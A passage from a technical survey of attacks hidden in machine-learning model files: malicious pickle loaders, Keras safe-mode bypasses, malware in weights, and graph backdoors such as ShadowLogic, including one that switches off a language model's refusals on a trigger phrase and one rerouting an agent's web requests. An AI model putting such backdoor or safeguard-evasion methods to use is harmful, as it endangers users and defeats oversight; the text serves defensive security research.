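The three BINPUT steps do not change the stack, and this program never uses what they record. None of its opcodes import or call anything, so it can only build a dictionary. A real model file has the same structure but many more steps, including calls to the functions that rebuild its tensors, and an attacker's code would run through another call like these.

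### Why an extra call can leave the model unchanged

Running a loading program L has two results. One is the returned object M. The other is everything else the program did on the way, such as reading files or opening network connections, which programmers call its *side effects*, E:

run(L) = (M, E)

An attacker who wants the model to keep working looks for a program L′ with run(L′) = (M, E′), which returns the same object M and differs only in its side effects. This is easy because pickle returns only what is on top of the stack at the end. L′ can make an extra call, discard the return value it leaves on the stack, and continue as the original program would have.

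HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) describes a PyTorch file in which the injected call came first. The program then discarded the call's result and continued with the usual start of a PyTorch file. In two other files, the call was in the middle of the data for rebuilding the tensors, and its result became the value of an extra dictionary entry. The weights were intact, but someone who listed the returned object's entries could have noticed the extra one.

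If somebody added such a call to the regression example and discarded its result, the software would still receive {'a': 2, 'c': 5} and compute 2x + 5 for every x. Poisoning can slightly reduce a model's accuracy on clean inputs, but an extra call in the loading program does not. A tester could try every possible input without finding a difference, because the evidence is in the opcodes and in what the computer does during loading.

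The attacker's code can also run later, when the application uses the model. BUILD sets attributes, and Kellas and colleagues point out that a malicious file could use it to overwrite one of the model object's methods with a reference to the attacker's code. A loading program can also change the weights before returning them, in which case M is no longer the same.

### Compiled Python in Keras Lambda layers

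The Lambda layers in a Keras file hold compiled Python, which a developer might use to rescale the input. Keras saves this bytecode in marshal, an internal Python format, and turns it back into a function when it loads the model. According to SC Media, older versions of Keras did this without any checks. A function planted by an attacker runs when Keras calls the layer, which can happen while Keras is still rebuilding the model and again at every inference.

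An inspector can read this code without running it. Zhao and colleagues added the header for the right version of Python to the stored bytecode and then used ordinary decompilers, which turn compiled code back into something close to the original source.

In April 2024, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates reports of software flaws, published *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models*. The flaw, listed as CVE-2024-3660 in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, let code in a Lambda layer run with all the permissions of the application that loaded the model. It affected software built with Keras versions before 2.13. Version 2.13 had introduced *safe mode*, a setting that blocks the loading of Lambda functions and is on by default. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* presents safe mode as a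 response to CVE-2024-3660, but the April advisory already distinguished versions before 2.13 from later ones, so the fix seems to have come before the public notice.

Researchers have since found several ways around safe mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes one in Keras 3.0.0 through 3.10.0. Keras had already changed its code in response to an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-1550. A longer advisory on the same bypass, OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), explains that a malicious file could get around that change without using the attacker's own bytecode, by passing harmful arguments to functionality built into Keras.

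Two more flaws became public in September 2025. When loading files in the older HDF5 format, Keras ignored the safe mode setting without warning, even if the user had explicitly turned it on, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the other flaw in *CVE-2025-9906* (2025). In the newer `.keras` format, a file's configuration could switch safe mode off, which allowed a Lambda layer in the same file to run.

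The most recent case, from July 2026, affects Keras 3.14.0. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), safe mode can be on, off or unset, and Keras treated "unset" as "off" when it rebuilt a Lambda layer outside the main loading function. Functions that rebuild a single layer or copy a model could trigger this. Corgea, a security company, notes that a company's internal tools for converting models may use such functions, so checking only where users upload models would miss some of the risk. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* rates the flaw "Important", the second-highest of four severity levels.

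These advisories show that attacks were possible on particular versions, but they do not measure how often anyone attempted them. The flaws had different causes, which suggests that safe mode is hard to enforce: a built-in function that could be used unsafely, a file format that the check did not cover, a setting that the file could change, and a wrong default. A user who relies on safe mode needs a current version of Keras and should still be wary of files from strangers.

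### TorchScript

Published research covers TorchScript much less. Some of the restricted Python code in a TorchScript file can run when the model is loaded, because a model component may define its own method for restoring its saved state. This code can use only the operations that PyTorch's interpreter provides, so it should be able to do less than a pickle program, which can import any Python module on the computer. How much less depends on which operations the installation includes.

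Nobody seems to have counted malicious TorchScript files separately. TorchScript files often have the extension `.pt`, as do many pickle-based PyTorch files, so a survey that identifies formats by extension mixes the two. Zhao and colleagues classified files this way and designed their detector for pickle and Keras, so the fact that they reported no malicious TorchScript models is weak evidence that there were none.

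### What researchers have found on Hugging Face

The largest of these surveys comes from Zhao and colleagues, who built a detector called MalHug with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. They collected the metadata of 760,999 Hugging Face models as of July 12, 2024, left out those with restricted access, and analyzed the remaining 705,991 on a copy of the site inside Ant Group's network. MalHug ran there for more than three months.

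For a pickle-based model, MalHug works in four steps:

1. It extracts the pickle program from the archive, lists the opcodes and looks for those that can import or call something.
2. If it finds any, it decompiles the program into a more readable form and extracts suspicious pieces of code.
3. It traces how data moves through that code. A program that reads system information and then passes it to a function that sends network requests is probably stealing it.
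4. It searches for known patterns, such as shell commands that attackers often use.

MalHug handles Keras models similarly after finding and decompiling their Lambda layers. Experienced researchers then reviewed the suspicious code by hand. They identified 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Lambda layers. They also found nine malicious dataset loading scripts, which are Python programs that prepare a dataset for use and are separate from model files.

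The survey shows that searching only for suspicious function names would work badly. The pickle files contained 3,775 uses of `getattr`, a standard Python function that looks up an attribute by name and can give access to dangerous functions. Zhao and colleagues checked the arguments and found no malicious use. Lambda layers were much rarer and more often harmful. The survey found only 72, and all 15 malicious Keras models used them.

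Ninety-one models out of 705,991 is about one in 7,800, or one in 6,300 excluding the 133,058 empty repositories. This is not the rate of attacks, because some of the 91 were *proofs of concept*, meaning experiments by researchers that did no direct harm. Zhao and colleagues do not say in their text how many. There were also fewer attackers than models, since one account, "star23", uploaded ten of the 91. That account labeled its models for research use, but they still opened connections to outside servers.

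Other factors would make the count too low. The survey covered only public models that were still online, so it missed any that Hugging Face had already removed. MalHug flagged 35 potentially unsafe TensorFlow operations, but Zhao and colleagues did not investigate them further. They had no reliable collection of known malicious models to test MalHug on, so nobody knows what share it misses. They also saw no code disguised to defeat their analysis, but MalHug reads code without running it and might well miss such code. The survey did not measure how many people loaded the 91 models or what harm followed.

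The evidence on growth is weaker still. Kellas and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues for a fivefold year-on-year increase in the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face. But Zhao and colleagues give no such figure in their text and describe only a "fluctuating but generally increasing trend", with the highest values in the first half of 2024. The fivefold increase may be an estimate from their monthly chart. Either way, the numbers are small. The 100 malicious models and scripts appeared over 28 months, fewer than four a month on average, so one account with ten models could shift the trend. Older malicious uploads also had more time to disappear before the survey, which would make recent months look worse in comparison.

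Individual cases show how these attacks work more than how common they are. On February 6, 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced finding two malicious models on Hugging Face and named the technique "nullifAI". Both contained a *reverse shell*, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. Hugging Face's security checks had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported them on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

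The pickle programs in these models began with the malicious call and became invalid shortly afterwards. To test whether code in a broken pickle still runs, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that wrote a line of text to a new file, then damaged a copy of it near the end. Loading the damaged copy produced an error but still created the file. The Pickle Machine runs each opcode as it reads it, without first checking that the whole program is valid. By the time a user sees a loading error and deletes the model, the malicious code may already have run.

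ReversingLabs thought that the two models looked more like tests of a new method than a finished attack. The models used an unusual form of compression that PyTorch's normal loading function cannot open, so a typical user would not have set off the reverse shell by loading them the usual way. ReversingLabs does not report how many models it examined, so its two discoveries cannot show how common the technique is. The files did get past Hugging Face's checks, and Hugging Face changed its scanner to handle broken pickles.

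A later investigation by the security company Rapid7 found a more complete attack. *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes PyTorch files that one Hugging Face account had uploaded. Loading them downloaded and started a *remote access trojan*, a program that gives an attacker lasting control of a computer. Two of the files were only 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them when Rapid7 looked. The attackers had not tried to preserve a working model and did not need one, since the download started as soon as the victim loaded the file.

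### What loading code can reach

Code that runs at loading has the same permissions as the application that opens the file. If a data scientist opens a model under their own account, the code can usually read their documents and any passwords or access keys available to that account. It can also start other programs and connect to other computers. *Hugging Face*, an article on the German technology site heise online, also mentions access to cameras and microphones. On a company server, the most valuable targets may be the keys to cloud storage. HiddenLayer reports having shown how easily a hijacked model could steal data from Amazon's S3 storage service once a company had deployed the model.

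The malicious files on Hugging Face used some of this access. The "star23" models gave an attacker a command line on Windows or Unix-like systems. Zhao and colleagues found one dataset script that sent saved passwords and cookies from Chrome to an outside server, and another that collected operating system details and a list of running programs. These two scripts were not model files, but a pickle program with the same permissions could do the same things.

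Poisoned weights cannot do any of this directly. They affect only the model's output, which can cause harm outside the model only if a person or another program acts on it. A poisoned language model could do serious damage if an application lets it run commands, but only with the access the application has given it. A malicious loading program does not depend on the model's output or on how people use the model.

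How much the attacker can do still depends on the computer that loads the model. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, by Trail of Bits, a security company that develops tools for analyzing pickle, points out that an attacker usually does not know what environment the code will run in. If the victim loads the model in an isolated process with few permissions, no stored credentials and no outgoing network access, the code may do little more than cause a crash. Trail of Bits sees this uncertainty as a reason for an attacker to use the loading instructions to attack the model itself, which is already in memory and which the victim intends to use.

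## Attacks that use load-time instructions and weights together

A loading program runs while the model is being loaded into memory, so it can attack the model as well as the computer. It can change the weights after reading them from disk, leaving the stored copy unchanged. The weights can also contain a hidden program or stolen data, which does nothing until some code extracts it.

### Sleepy Pickle

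An isolated environment can stop a loading program from stealing files, but it has to let the model's answers out, or the model is useless. In June 2024 Trail of Bits presented an attack, called Sleepy Pickle, that takes advantage of this. It has four steps:

1. The attacker takes a pickle file that contains an ordinary model and adds code to its loading program. The stored weights stay as they were.
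2. The victim receives the file, perhaps through a phishing message or an intercepted download, and opens it.
3. The loading program rebuilds the model, and the added code alters it in memory. The code either changes some of the weights or replaces some of the model object's methods, which are the functions that an application calls to use the model.
4. The application receives the altered model and uses it as normal.

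Sleepy Pickle changes the returned object M itself and needs hardly any side effects. If the added code edits the weights, the model in use has

θ_used = θ_stored + Δ

where Δ is an edit that the attacker works out in advance and puts in the loading program.

Trail of Bits demonstrated a combined attack on GPT-2 XL. It used a modified version of ROME, the method that rewrites one association in a single matrix, to compute an edit that taught the model that drinking bleach cures the flu. It then added code to the original model's file to apply the edit at loading. This made the file less than 0.1% larger. The model's 1.5 billion weights take up about 6 GB at four bytes each, so 0.1% is about 6 MB. A ROME edit needs far less, because a few thousand numbers determine it.

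The added code also checked the computer's time zone and applied the edit only in a chosen one. This condition is harder to discover than the trigger of an ordinary backdoor, which a tester might find by trying enough inputs. In any other time zone, Δ is zero and the model in memory is the original, so no input can reveal the edit. A security team could approve the model in one country, and the company could then run the altered version in another.

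Trail of Bits did not report how often the model gave the false advice, or any measurements of its other answers. ROME's results on single facts in the same model make it likely that the edit worked. Still, the demonstration is better evidence that the sequence works than of how reliably it works.

The other two demonstrations did not touch the weights, even in memory. They replaced the method that the application calls to get an answer, so that the user receives

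ŷ = h(x, G(θ, x))

where x is the input and h is a function the attacker wrote. In one demonstration, h recorded the private data that users submitted, and returned all of it when somebody sent in a document containing a secret word. A firewall is unlikely to stop this, because the data leaves as an ordinary answer through the application's public interface. In the other, h added malicious links to summaries of web pages. Trail of Bits points out that an attacker could tailor each link to the page, which would make it look more natural.

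The weights altered by Sleepy Pickle exist only in memory, but the model file contains the added code and the edit, so its digest differs from that of the original file. Trail of Bits says that the attack leaves no trace on the disk and that a static comparison cannot detect the changes, which is right about the altered weights but too strong for the file as a whole.

Malicious code in any pickle file, even one that contains no model, can alter models the victim loads together with it. A company that checks its models carefully could therefore still be exposed through, for example, a pickled dataset.

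### Sticky Pickle and re-saved models

Sleepy Pickle has to run again every time somebody loads the model, because its changes disappear from memory when the application closes. If a user fine-tunes the model and saves it, Python writes a new loading program without the attacker's code. Trail of Bits expected this to make the attack ineffective in most cases. That seems right for replaced methods, but probably not for edited weights. Saving a model writes out the weights in memory, so the new file should contain the edited weights, θ + Δ, unless fine-tuning has undone the edit. The attack would then become ordinary weight poisoning, which could be detected by comparing the stored tensors.

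Sticky Pickle, a variant that Trail of Bits described in a second post, preserves the code as well. When the infected file loads, the code attaches a hidden copy of itself to the model object and interferes with how the application saves pickle files, so the next file the user saves carries the same code. A user who fine-tunes the model and publishes it can therefore spread the attack without knowing. The code can also take a different form in each new file, so a defender who has found one infected file cannot find the others by searching for identical bytes.

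This persistence depends on the user saving the model with pickle. Saving only the weights, in SafeTensors, should keep the code out of the new file, but any edits to the weights would carry over. Trail of Bits presented both techniques as its own demonstrations and reported no case of an attacker using them.

### Data in the low bits of the weights

The weights can carry hidden data because many models store them more precisely than they need to. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a number e, and 23 fraction bits that form a number f. Its value is normally

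(−1)^s × (1 + f/2²³) × 2^(e − 127)

Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022) worked through the example of −0.0078125 in *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, a HiddenLayer study. This number is −2⁻⁷, so its fraction bits are all zero. Setting all 23 of them to one almost doubles it, to about −0.015625. Setting only the last eight raises f from 0 to 255, which shifts the value by 255/2²³ × 2⁻⁷, or about 0.00000024, roughly 0.003% of the weight. Because the exponent scales the fraction, the last eight bits can hardly ever change a weight in this format by a larger percentage.

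An attacker who uses eight bits of each weight can hide one byte of data per weight. The largest layer of ResNet18, a small image-recognition model, has 2,359,296 weights, so it can hold about 2.4 MB. Wickens and colleagues hid ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment) in a ResNet18 file. When PyTorch opened the file, code in the file's loading instructions recovered the ransomware and ran it.

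Wickens and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy the altered model lost, and relied on earlier research for the claim that such losses are small. That research includes *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021), which put 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB copy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and reduced its accuracy by no more than 1%. The malware overwrote entire weights that had little or no effect on the output. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) took the simpler approach of overwriting the low bits of all the weights in a layer, and found room for a significant amount of data in every model it examined.

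Large language models offer less room for this simple method. Many use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only seven fraction bits. Overwriting the last eight bits would replace the whole fraction and one bit of the exponent. Quantization also destroys hidden data by rounding away the low bits. *MEASER* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to survive quantization, using error-correcting codes and an encoding that adapts to the size of each weight. In tests on four open language models, the method recovered the hidden data without any bit errors, both after quantization and after fine-tuning that updated only a small part of the model.

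### Why hidden data needs a reader

Malware hidden in the weights does nothing by itself, because the runtime only calculates with the weights, and a hidden byte changes a value only slightly. Other code must locate the data, reassemble the bits in order and pass the result to software that can execute it. In the ransomware demonstration, code in the loading program did all of this. Tan and colleagues also needed a second component, which they added to the serialized model file.

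If the data hidden in the weights is stolen information, the attack needs no malicious loading program, because the attacker can read the data on their own computer. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a supplier whose customer runs its training code on private data, in an environment that the supplier cannot contact. The code writes some of the private data into the weights. Once the customer publishes the model, the supplier downloads it and reads the data back. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents this way without losing accuracy.

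An attacker who already controls the loading program could put the malware in that program or have the program download it. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, note that real attackers using compromised models have typically kept their malicious code outside the weights. Hiding the malware in the weights helps conceal the attack, because the loading program then needs only code that handles tensors, which looks less suspicious than malware.

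Statistical tests on the weights are a weak defense. Wickens and colleagues had limited success with them, typically only when the hidden data was an unencrypted script. Encrypted data is hard to detect because it looks random, as the low bits of normal weights already do. The researchers concluded that the best approach is to look for the code that runs when the model loads.

Data can also be hidden in the order of the weights, without changing any of their values. The units in a hidden layer of a neural network have no natural order. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of a two-layer network, P is a matrix that shuffles the hidden units, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

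W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

because Pᵀ reverses the shuffle. A layer with n units has n! possible orders, so the choice of order can encode up to log₂(n!) bits. Wood and Stringer extended this idea to all the weights of a language model and calculated that Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, can hold about 714 kB. They stored an animated image of nearly that size in the model and recovered it perfectly. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at 98.7% of positions. In exact arithmetic the match would be perfect, and their tests on a smaller model, TinyLlama, suggest that the differences come from rounding.

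Defenders can use the same property, because another random shuffle destroys the hidden order without changing what the model computes. In Wood and Stringer's tests on TinyLlama, shuffling made data hidden by three older methods unrecoverable in every trial. The tests did not include MEASER. A defender can shuffle a model without knowing whether it contains hidden data, but has to read the weights without running any code that came with them.

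### Where an investigator has to look

In Sleepy Pickle's GPT-2 XL demonstration, the false medical advice came from the weights in memory, as it would in a poisoned model, but the loading program had altered those weights. An investigator who compared the stored tensors with the originals would find no difference, and a backdoor detector that examined only the stored tensors would have nothing to detect. Copying the tensors into a SafeTensors file before examining them is a sensible precaution, but the copy would omit the code that caused the problem.

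To reproduce the behavior, the investigator has to load the original file in isolation, with its own loading program, under the same conditions as the incident, including details such as the time zone. The investigator then has to examine the model's methods, as well as its weights, in memory.

A model with malware hidden in its weights behaves almost normally. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy will show that they have changed, but testing the model's answers will not show what the change is for. The harm comes from the code that reads the hidden data, and that code might arrive separately from the model.

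The code that puts a backdoor in a model's weights may also be in the training software and never in the model file. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, software that trains and runs models. The extension detected training images that carried an invisible mark and amplified their effect on the weights. A single poisoned image was enough to create a backdoor with a success rate above 97% on three standard image datasets.

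The table compares what each attack leaves in the weights.

| Attack | Location of the malicious instructions | Stored weights | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepy Pickle with a weight edit | Loading program | Original | Altered |
| Sleepy Pickle with a replaced method | Loading program | Original | Original |
| Malware hidden in the weights | Loading program, or code that arrives separately | Altered or reordered | Same as stored |
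| Training extension of Rahaman and colleagues | Training software, outside the artifact | Altered | Same as stored |

Defenses often cover only one layer. Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall, a safer way to load pickle files, to stop pickle programs from running an attacker's code, including code that overwrites a model's methods. They left manipulated weights to other defenses. Sleepy Pickle falls within PickleBall's scope even when it edits the weights, because the edit depends on code in the pickle program. A loader that blocks this code keeps the weights as they were on disk and prevents the file's own loading program from recovering hidden malware. It does not help if the attacker poisoned the weights before saving them.

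## Changing the computational graph

A safer pickle loader blocks calls that a model does not need, but it does not protect against an altered computational graph G, because the runtime executes every operation in the graph. An attacker who can edit G can add a rule such as "if the picture contains a red square, answer 'fish'", built from the same additions, multiplications and comparisons as the rest of the model. The rule then runs at every inference, and the original weights θ do not change.

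### How a graph stores operations, constants and branches

Each node in an ONNX file names an operator, its inputs and its outputs. In ONNX's linear regression example, the multiplication node's output is named r, and the addition node lists r as an input. Only these names connect the nodes, so a new node becomes part of the calculation once a later node lists its output as an input.

Branches are a standard feature of the format. According to the official ONNX documentation page *If*, the If operator takes a single true-or-false value and runs one of two smaller graphs stored inside the node. ONNX's *Introduction to the IR* explains that an inner graph can have its own initializers (stored constants) and use values from the graph around it. An inspector who lists only the outer graph's nodes and constants will miss whatever is in the branches.

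The ONNX specification requires that a graph contain no cycles, that every node output have a unique name, and that each node come after the nodes whose results it uses. ONNX provides a tool that checks files against the specification. These rules ensure that a runtime can run the graph. They do not cover the calculation's purpose, so a graph with a backdoor can pass every check.

Export software usually generates the graph from the developer's code, and other programs may then optimize it or convert it for particular hardware. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes attacks at this stage. In one, ImpNet, a compromised compiler adds the trigger detector. The detector does not appear in the developer's source code, and an honest publisher could release the altered file without knowing. An outsider can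 also download a finished graph, edit it and upload it again.

### The general form of a graph backdoor

Let f be the original model and f′ the edited one. A graph backdoor then has the form

f′(x) = f(x) + g(x)·δ(x)

where g(x) is 0 unless the trigger is present and 1 if it is, and δ(x) is the change that the attacker wants. The formula separates two things that an inspector needs to find out, namely when the added logic acts and what it does.

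Suppose a small model scores loan applications from two whole numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5

A bank approves any application that scores 50 or more. The attacker adds a test that gives g = 1 only if x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 7, and sets δ to 40.

| x₁ | x₂ | f(x) | g(x) | f′(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 13 | Reject |
| 4 | 6 | 31 | 0 | 31 | Reject |
| 4 | 7 | 34 | 1 | 74 | Approve |
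| 5 | 7 | 36 | 0 | 36 | Reject |

The score jumps from 34 to 74 at the trigger, while the scores on either side of it are exactly right. In the edited graph, the added term is zero for every input without the trigger, so accuracy on those inputs cannot change. Poisoned training, as in Gu and colleagues' digit networks, only approximately preserves that accuracy.

Random testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. If each input can be any whole number from 0 to 255, only one of the 65,536 possible applications gets the wrong score. A tester who tries 10,000 at random has about an 86% chance of missing it. A looser trigger is much easier to find. If the attacker tested only for x₂ = 7, one application in 256 would set off the backdoor, and 10,000 random tests would almost certainly include some that did.

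The change δ can also depend on the input. To make the score a fixed number t whenever the trigger is present, the attacker can set δ(x) = t − f(x), so that f(x) cancels. With t = 0, the application (4, 7) would score 34 + (0 − 34) = 0. A graph can produce the same results with an If node that selects between the normal answer and the attacker's, or with only multiplication and addition, so searching for If nodes cannot rule out a backdoor.

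### Backdoors in the architecture's source code

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that puts a branch of this kind in the source code that defines a network. The attacker publishes the code, and the victim copies it and may train the network on clean data. Engineers often copy model definitions from open-source projects, and well-known architectures already circulate in different versions, so a small difference might not arouse suspicion.

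Bober-Irizar and colleagues demonstrated the design on a version of AlexNet. They replaced a pooling layer, which shrinks the network's intermediate results to a fixed size, with one that also received the original image. The new layer looked for a trigger and, if it found one, added large values to its output, which disrupted the calculation in later layers.

Their first trigger was a small block of white pixels, but white areas in ordinary pictures could also set off the detector, so they switched to a checkerboard of three by three pixels. The new detector measured bright and dark pixels in the same small region and multiplied the two measurements, so the product was large only if both were present. This detector serves as g, but its output is a continuous number that stays close to zero on most clean images, whereas g in the loan example is exactly 0 or 1.

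The main tests used VGG-11, another image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The altered network classified 80.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary one. With the checkerboard in the corner, the altered network's accuracy fell to 10.0%, the same as random guessing, while the ordinary network still reached 77.8%. A data-poisoning attack based on BadNets did about as well as the architectural one, with 81.2% on clean images and 10.1% on triggered ones. For each attack, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained 50 networks and reported the most effective one that was still accurate enough on clean images. A real attacker could also pick the best of 50, but a typical attempt would be less successful.

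With this design, the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives, because they do not know how the later layers will respond to the disturbance once the victim has trained them. In one test on celebrities' faces, the retrained network labeled every image containing the trigger as Will Smith. For the backdoor to survive retraining, the detector also needs a path from the image to the output with no trainable parameters, since training could otherwise cancel its effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that defenders reject architectures with such a path.

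They also modified an automatic architecture search to look for backdoors. It found networks that did slightly worse when the trigger was present, but the difference was too small to matter. This is mild evidence that strong backdoors of this kind do not arise by accident, at least among the fairly simple designs the search could produce.

People who read the architecture may still overlook an added branch. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one.

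### ShadowLogic and the exported file

An attacker who edits a finished model can choose which wrong answer it gives, because the later layers are already trained and the added branch can act directly on the output. Bober-Irizar and colleagues mention that Li and colleagues inserted a backdoor into a compiled neural network in 2021. HiddenLayer, the security company that hid ransomware in a ResNet18 file, applied the approach to ONNX in October 2024 and called it ShadowLogic. Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) describe the method as novel in *ShadowLogic*. Given the earlier work, their main contribution seems to be showing how easily it works on popular models in a widely used format.

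Wickens and colleagues first targeted ResNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The added branch checked for pure red pixels and, if it found any, pushed the answer toward "tench", a type of fish. They tested 11 photographs, each with and without a red square in the corner. The original model labeled all 22 images correctly. The edited model gave the same labels for the 11 clean images but labeled all 11 images with the square "tench".

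The result convincingly demonstrates that the branch works, but 11 clean photographs are too few to show much about how often it would activate by accident. Even with no false activations in 11 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 24%, at the 95% confidence level. The test looked for red pixels anywhere in the image, so a photograph of a bright red car might activate the branch. A more specific pattern would make this less likely.

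A second version needed no mark on the image. Whenever the original model's answer was "German shepherd", the branch changed it to "pomeranian". The other three photographs in the demonstration kept their labels. This change could easily go unnoticed in overall accuracy, because on a test with equal numbers of images from all 1,000 classes, getting one class entirely wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Checking the results for German shepherds separately would reveal the problem.

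Wickens and colleagues also edited YOLO, a model that marks several objects at once in pictures or video and is common in smart cameras. Their trigger was a person and a cup in the same scene. When the model detected both, the branch removed the person from its output. Somebody could use this trigger in front of a real camera without altering the video. But people often hold cups, so a test on everyday scenes might well uncover the branch. Wickens and colleagues report no loss of performance, but they support this only with a visual comparison rather than measurements.

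### ShadowLogic in language models

The same post describes a backdoor in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. A trigger phrase made the model output a fixed sentence the researchers had chosen. A language model runs its graph once for each token it generates, so the added logic had to record whether the trigger had already appeared. It stored this record in the model's cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens.

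Making a model output a fixed sentence is of limited use to an attacker. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in a paper also called *ShadowLogic*, used a trigger phrase to switch off a model's refusals. Their design relies on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction in a model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses a harmful request. The edited graph contains a vector based on this direction and applies it only when the trigger phrase is present. The vector acts on the internal layers rather than directly on the final output, but the formula f′(x) = f(x) + g(x)·δ(x) still describes the result if δ(x) is the resulting change in the output.

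Schulz and colleagues tested Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B on harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection.

| Model | Attack success, unmodified | Attack success, edited graph |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 70% |

The edited models took about 1.2% longer to respond, or roughly 5 milliseconds on top of 400. A user would not notice this, and ordinary variation in server load could hide it from a monitoring system.

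According to the paper's subtitle, backdoors can be placed in "any" language model whose files are accessible, but Schulz and colleagues tested only two small ones. They also give no separate success rate for the edited models without the trigger phrase. They report only that ordinary completions looked the same as before, so it is unclear whether the safeguards remained fully intact for other users. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner that inspects graphs and has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks are practical. Tests by other groups on larger models would strengthen the evidence.

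*Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, January 2026) described an edited graph for Microsoft's Phi-4 that sent the model's web requests through an attacker's server while its replies to the user looked normal.

### How readable the added logic is

In the loan example, an inspector who reads the edited graph can work out the whole backdoor from the numbers 4 and 7, the comparison and the 40 points. Other designs are harder to read. Wickens and colleagues point out that a trigger can depend on a checksum, a short number computed from the whole input. The inspector could then see that the graph tests for something, but might not be able to find an input that passes the test. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, which uses digital signatures, provably has the same property.

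Wickens and colleagues also note that an attacker can embed a second trained model to detect the trigger, which Gu and colleagues' attacker could not do. The inspector would find the second model, but its weights would be as hard to interpret as any others. The graph would show only that this model's output affects the final answer, not what the trigger is, which might be a topic or a face.

Schulz and colleagues tried to make their trigger logic resemble ordinary model operations, partly by expressing a condition as a matrix multiplication. Large models contain many matrix multiplications, so an unusual one does not stand out. A defender who has a trusted copy of the graph could find it by comparing the two.

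Scanners have already flagged suspicious graphs in public models. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 findings in 51,700 models. These totals cover every kind of problem, not just graph backdoors. The flagged files include `SoccerTwos.onnx`, which Guardian labeled as containing an architectural backdoor. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches, and Childress and colleagues treat them as unconfirmed. Some may be unusual but legitimate parts of a model.

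### Graph operations that reach the host computer

Running a graph on an input x produces an output y, but it can also have side effects E on the computer:

run(G, θ, x) = (y, E)

ShadowLogic changes y. Some formats also let an attacker change E, because their operations can do more than arithmetic. TensorFlow has operations that read and write files, which developers use to load data and record results, and others that communicate between computers. Its developers warn in their security documentation that models are programs.

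Scanners can easily recognize obvious operations such as `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. *My model is malware to you* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TensorAbuse, an attack that uses less obvious operations in TensorFlow 2.15.0. The researchers identified 1,083 persistent functions, meaning functions that a saved model can contain, and used language models to classify what each one can do. They found five main kinds of capability. Most of the functions are not necessarily dangerous, but the researchers used 20 of them to build four attacks, which leaked a file, revealed the victim's IP address, ran the attacker's code and gave the attacker a command line. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, detected none of the four. The researchers reported the problem to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, so later versions may detect these attacks.

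Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, automated more of the search. Both work for the security company Palo Alto Networks. They had a language model go through the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 in repeated steps, choosing at each step among four tools:

- one that identifies which functions a saved model can contain
- one that judges whether a function could read or write files, or send or receive data over a network
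- one that looks up TensorFlow's documentation
- one that searches the web for other descriptions of the function

People then checked the results. Nabeel and Starov list seven examples: two for reading files, two for writing files, two for sending data and one for receiving data. One example is a function for printing text that can add to a file, and another is a debugging function that can send data to another computer. They do not give a total, so their search cannot confirm or update Zhu and colleagues' count.

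They also present two attacks hidden in a toy model that multiplies its input by five. When somebody uses the model, one attack steals a file before the model returns the correct product, and the other installs malware. The published examples might not work unchanged on a victim's computer, because they pass data through a Python function and a SavedModel does not store Python code. For detection, Nabeel and Starov propose asking a language model to search the graph for suspicious sequences, such as reading a file and then sending data. They report no measurements of how well this works.

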